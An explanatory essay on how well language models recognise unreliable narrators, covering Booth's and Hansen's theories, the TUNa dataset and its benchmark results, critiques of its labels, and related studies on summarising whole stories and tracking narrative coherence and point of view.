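In the one direct test so far, language models recognised signs of an unreliable narrator better than chance but far less well than trained readers. The test used short texts and fairly weak models. Some narrators labelled unreliable in the test seem perfectly trustworthy, so a low score doesn't always mean a model misread the text.

### What makes a narrator unreliable

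The critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "unreliable narrator" in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). He calls narrators reliable if they speak or behave "in accordance with the norms of the work" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Unreliability*), and unreliable if they don't. These norms are those of the implied author, the version of the author that a reader infers from the text. *Revisiting ‘Third-Person’ Narrative Unreliability* (Álvarez-Amorós, 2021) takes Booth's idea to cover disagreements about facts as well as values.

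Huckleberry Finn is a good example of an unreliable narrator. Huck protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and then feels guilty about it, but Mark Twain expects the reader to see that Huck did right. Twain and the reader share the irony, while Huck is unaware of it.

*Unreliability* summarises the work of the theorist James Phelan, who points out that narrators report, interpret and judge events, and may be reliable at one of these and unreliable at another. The narrator of Ambrose Bierce's "Oil of Dog" recalls helping his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he thinks nature provided for the purpose. The reader has no reason to doubt that the babies went into the river, only how the narrator interprets and judges it.

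In a 2007 article, Hansen sorted unreliability into four kinds according to where the reader finds the evidence:

- **Intranarrational:** in the narrator's own words, such as hesitations and contradictions.
- **Internarrational:** in a different version of events from someone else.
- **Intertextual:** in the narrator's resemblance to a familiar type of character, such as a madman.
- **Extratextual:** in a conflict with the reader's own knowledge or values.

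### The TUNa dataset

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, used the first three kinds to build TUNa, short for "Texts with Unreliable Narrators". It has 817 first-person texts: 499 passages of fiction from Project Gutenberg, 106 blog posts, 112 Reddit posts and 100 hotel reviews. The Reddit posts come from a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every text has a separate label for each kind of unreliability. (The short examples that follow are invented.)

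The intranarrational label depends on verbal tics, small signs of doubt or unease in how the narrator tells the story. The sentence "I think it was a Tuesday, though I'd had a few drinks, and you may not believe this" contains three tics. Brei and colleagues list seven types, including hedging, digressions, a defensive tone and admissions of bias or poor memory, and any one type is enough for the label.

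The internarrational label covers two situations. In one, another character contradicts the narrator: "I parked beautifully. My wife got out, looked, and asked who would pay for the hedge." In the other, the narrator describes an unreliable past self and shows no sign of having changed: "In those days I wrote to the Queen every week about the pigeons. I was right, too."

The intertextual label identifies one of four stock types, which come from a study by William Riggan:

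- The **naïf** doesn't understand what is going on: "The kind man offered to mind my suitcase while I bought the tickets. He must have been called away."
- The **madman** is highly emotional and feels persecuted: "They were laughing at the bus stop, all of them, and I knew why!"
- The **pícaro** is a rogue who lives by cunning: "The hotel sacked me on Monday, but I still had the uniform, so on Tuesday I collected tips at the one across the road."
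- The **clown** turns the accepted version upside down: "They say the choir threw me out. I prefer to think I set it free."

Ten people who had or were working towards degrees in English literature labelled the texts. At least two of them read each text, which took about five minutes, and then discussed any disagreement. For the most complicated narrators, this took up to 20 minutes. Before the discussions, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.75 for tics, 0.71 for contradiction and 0.73 for stock types. For tics, that means a pair of annotators gave the same answer on about 88% of texts.

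### How the models did

Brei and colleagues tested six generative models. Each prompt included the definitions, a text, and an instruction to answer with a single letter and no explanation. Some prompts also had one or three solved examples per label.

They also fine-tuned the four open models on fiction passages, both in no special order (ordinary fine-tuning) and from easy to hard (curriculum learning). To sort the passages by difficulty, they had a model count the traits of each label in each passage. A passage with traits of only one stock type counted as easy, and one that mixed types, such as madman and clown, counted as hard. Curriculum learning used the easier half before the harder half.

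The test set contained another 126 fiction passages and all the blog posts, Reddit posts and reviews. The next table gives macro F1, which weights all labels equally, averaged over the four sources. The scores for guessing follow from how common each label is.

| | Random guessing | Best result | Best model and method | o3-mini, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics (2 labels) | 0.47 | 0.64 | Llama 3.3 70B, one example per label | 0.42 |
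| Contradiction (3 labels) | 0.26 | 0.36 | Phi-3 medium, fine-tuned | 0.32 |
| Stock types (5 labels) | 0.18 | 0.31 | Llama 3.3 70B, one example per label | 0.19 |

Much of the drop in score from tics to stock types comes from the difference in the number of labels. The best model beat guessing by 0.17 on tics, 0.10 on contradiction and 0.13 on stock types. These are the best results from 26 combinations of model and method, so they somewhat overstate the models' ability. On tics, two annotators scored against each other would get about 0.87, well above the best model's 0.64. The short texts therefore contain enough information for trained readers to apply the definitions consistently.

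The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest score on tics with every kind of prompt, and always did worse than guessing. Most of the Reddit posts have tics, and a program that always answered "tics" would score 0.46 on them. Zero-shot, o3-mini scored 0.40, so it must have missed at least a fifth of the Reddit posts with tics. It may have required stronger evidence than the annotators did. Other models made the opposite mistake and took ordinary phrases for hedging or defensiveness.

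On stock types, o3-mini scored near the bottom, about level with guessing. Its zero-shot scores on the four sources average 0.19. (The main results list 0.17, which is its score on hotel reviews alone.) But it had the best zero-shot score on contradiction.

Models also tended to label narrators "madman" merely for describing emotions, and to predict contradictions from other characters that never came. The unchanged past self was especially hard to detect. After curriculum learning, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.78 for narrators without either form of contradiction, 0.39 for those contradicted by another character, and 0.03 for unchanged past selves.

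### From fiction to real accounts

All the training passages were fiction, so the blogs, posts and reviews test whether the training carries over to accounts by real people. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after curriculum learning.

| Macro F1 | Fiction | Blogs | Reddit | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tics, zero-shot | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tics, trained | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
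| Contradiction, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Contradiction, trained | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Stock types, zero-shot | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Stock types, trained | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Training on fiction helped the model find verbal tics in all three kinds of real-life account, though it helped least on Reddit. For stock character types, the training helped only on fiction, and the model's score on blogs fell.

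The gains on contradiction are less impressive than they look, because the model could improve simply by answering "reliable" more often. About four-fifths of the fiction passages available for training had no contradiction. A program that always answered "reliable" would score 0.31 on fiction and 0.32 on reviews, only slightly less than the trained model. Mistral 7B seems to have learned to give that answer every time after ordinary fine-tuning, because its scores on both match the program's to a hundredth of a percentage point.

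Brei and colleagues conclude that training data improves performance, but the effect depends on the model. Phi-3 medium's score on tics fell from 0.60 without fine-tuning or examples to 0.52 after fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B did better on all three tasks when given one example per label than when fine-tuned. Those examples also came from fiction, yet the model recognised stock types better in blogs (0.43) than in fiction (0.33).

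The encoder models did worse. BERT scored 0.48 on tics in fiction but averaged only 0.18 across the test sets. Encoders trained to detect sarcasm also do worse on unfamiliar sources.

### Do the labels identify unreliable narrators?

Hedging can be a sign of care. One of TUNa's examples of an unreliable narrator is the opening of Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*, whose narrator regrets that he is writing from memory because he has lost his notes and pictures. If he had invented the details without admitting the loss, he would show one fewer verbal tic that counts as a sign of unreliability, but he would deserve less trust.

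Hansen, in *Unreliable Narration in Cinema*, agrees that such signs "do not necessarily make the narrator unreliable". The reader also has to reject the narrator's version and work out what really happened. Two of Hansen's film examples show that the signs and the unreliability can each occur without the other. In *Vanilla Sky*, the hero appears to be losing his mind, but faulty software in the simulated world where he lives causes the strange things he experiences. In *A Beautiful Mind*, the mathematician John Nash has hallucinations, and for the first half of the film the audience sees them as ordinary people.

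Some of TUNa's labels for real accounts are hard to defend. A blogger whose 95-year-old grandfather is dying wonders how her grandmother can say goodbye after more than 50 years together. TUNa's label for the narrator is "madman", because of the strong emotions. A model given no examples answered that the narrator was reliable, which seems the better answer. After one example it switched to "madman", and Brei and colleagues present this switch as learning.

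Another model learned to find tics in a student's post about party funding. The explanation for that label is hedging, but the examples, such as "super fancy" and "spends a ton of money", are emphatic and express no doubt.

Contradiction seems a stronger sign because it brings in another point of view, but it doesn't show who is right. TUNa labels a hotel reviewer who complains of weak coffee and a hard mattress as contradicted because a friend had recommended the hotel. The friend may have stayed in a better room or may like hard mattresses. On the Reddit forum, people often post because someone disagrees with them, so unsurprisingly 63 of the 112 posts have this label.

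A narrator who fits a stock type isn't necessarily wrong, either. One reviewer warned that a "free breakfast" was only coffee and a biscuit or two. The annotator found the wording clever and labelled the reviewer a pícaro, but if the breakfast really was that small, the review is reliable. Of the 112 Reddit posts, 96 have a stock type, which is probably a much larger share than most readers would distrust.

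*Unreliability* makes a more basic objection to this category, arguing that readers decide a narrator is naive or mad from what the narrator says and their own knowledge of the world, without having to compare the narrator with similar characters in other books.

The naïf label comes closest to Booth's idea, at least for Huck, whose passage is TUNa's standard example of the type. But readers recognise Huck's error because they believe slavery is wrong, which makes his unreliability extratextual in Hansen's terms, the kind TUNa leaves out. Including that kind would have been difficult because the label would depend on the reader. The theorist Ansgar Nünning made this point about Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, arguing that a reader who shared the narrator's desires would see nothing wrong with his account.

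So none of the three labels captures what Booth meant, a gap between the narrator and the author. It isn't clear that any label could for the real accounts, because the author and narrator of a blog post or hotel review are normally the same person, and there is no hidden author to signal to the reader. *Unreliability* explains in its discussion of autobiography that readers then have to compare the account with reality or with other accounts. TUNa, however, contains no independent record of what happened at the hotel.

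TUNa also excludes people who mean to deceive. Brei and colleagues took only the real reviews from a collection of real and fake ones. They cite Booth for this exclusion, but he wrote only that unreliable narrators are "more often" unaware of something, which allows for narrators who lie. Some later theorists count lying among the causes of unreliability. Excluding deceivers keeps the task separate from lie detection, though nobody can be sure that every blogger was sincere.

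High agreement among the annotators shows only that they applied the definitions in the same way. People can agree that a passage contains hedging but disagree about whether to trust the narrator. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence that they can't recognise unreliable narrators. A much stronger model might not score much higher if it used its own judgement about whom to believe.

### Whole stories

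TUNa's longest text has 1,050 tokens, or roughly 800 words, and the fiction passages average fewer than 200 tokens. Many novels reveal only gradually that the narrator is unreliable, so even an expert may find no reason to doubt the narrator in a passage from an early chapter.

An earlier study, *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used 25 complete stories of up to 9,900 tokens from nine writers. The stories were unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them or on any commentary about them. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, and the writers rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and analysis. The writers also confirmed whether their narrators were reliable.

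| Average rating of the summaries | 15 stories with reliable narrators | 10 stories with unreliable narrators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.45 | 3.28 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.29 | 2.89 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.60 | 2.45 |

All three models did worse on stories with unreliable narrators, but the differences are small given how few stories there were. Four of the writers supplied 20 of the 25 stories, so one strict writer who often used unreliable narrators could account for much of the gap.

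In one story, GPT-4 repeated an unreliable narrator's opinion as fact. The narrator, who claims to want a "small, normal life", meets a woman and decides that she is just like him, adding that she loves travelling. GPT-4's summary stated that the two share a desire for a simple life. The only support for this is the narrator's word, and her love of travel suggests the opposite. Google's search summaries made a similar mistake when they repeated the *Onion*'s advice about eating rocks.

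This kind of test is closer to Booth's idea than TUNa is, because the writers know what they wanted readers to think and a model can't do well just by spotting phrases such as "I think". But the ratings don't separate how a summary treats the narrator from everything else that makes it good or bad.

### Work since TUNa

No direct successor to TUNa seems to have appeared by late 2026, but some newer studies test abilities that a reader of unreliable narration needs, such as noticing when a story doesn't make sense. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested six models on pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. At the point where a story stopped making sense, the models' internal states separated the two kinds well. Most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the story, and when the models were asked, the problem showed up less often in their answers than it had in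 their internal states.

If the same happens with narrators, a model could register a contradiction in chapter two and still treat the narrator as reliable in chapter ten. The study didn't test this. Its incoherent stories were simply faulty, whereas a reader with an unreliable narrator also has to decide that the author intended the contradiction.

Another such ability is keeping track of whose view a passage gives. *FocalLens* (2026) tested GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Jane Austen's *Persuasion* and on Gilman's "The Yellow Wallpaper", whose narrator comes to believe that a woman is trapped behind the pattern on her wall. All three models identified the grammatical point of view perfectly. They were less good at identifying whose perceptions shape the narration (focalization), and worst at recognising passages that show characters only from outside. The study didn't test whether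 the models could tell if the narrators were reliable. Both works are famous, so the models could also have drawn on published criticism.

*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes measuring how much the rest of a book matters by asking models the same question twice, first with only a passage and then with the full text. When the narrator is unreliable, a good reader should often trust the passage at first and change its mind after reading the full text. Unpublished stories like those of Subbiah and colleagues would suit this experiment well because their writers could state exactly where the narrator goes wrong.
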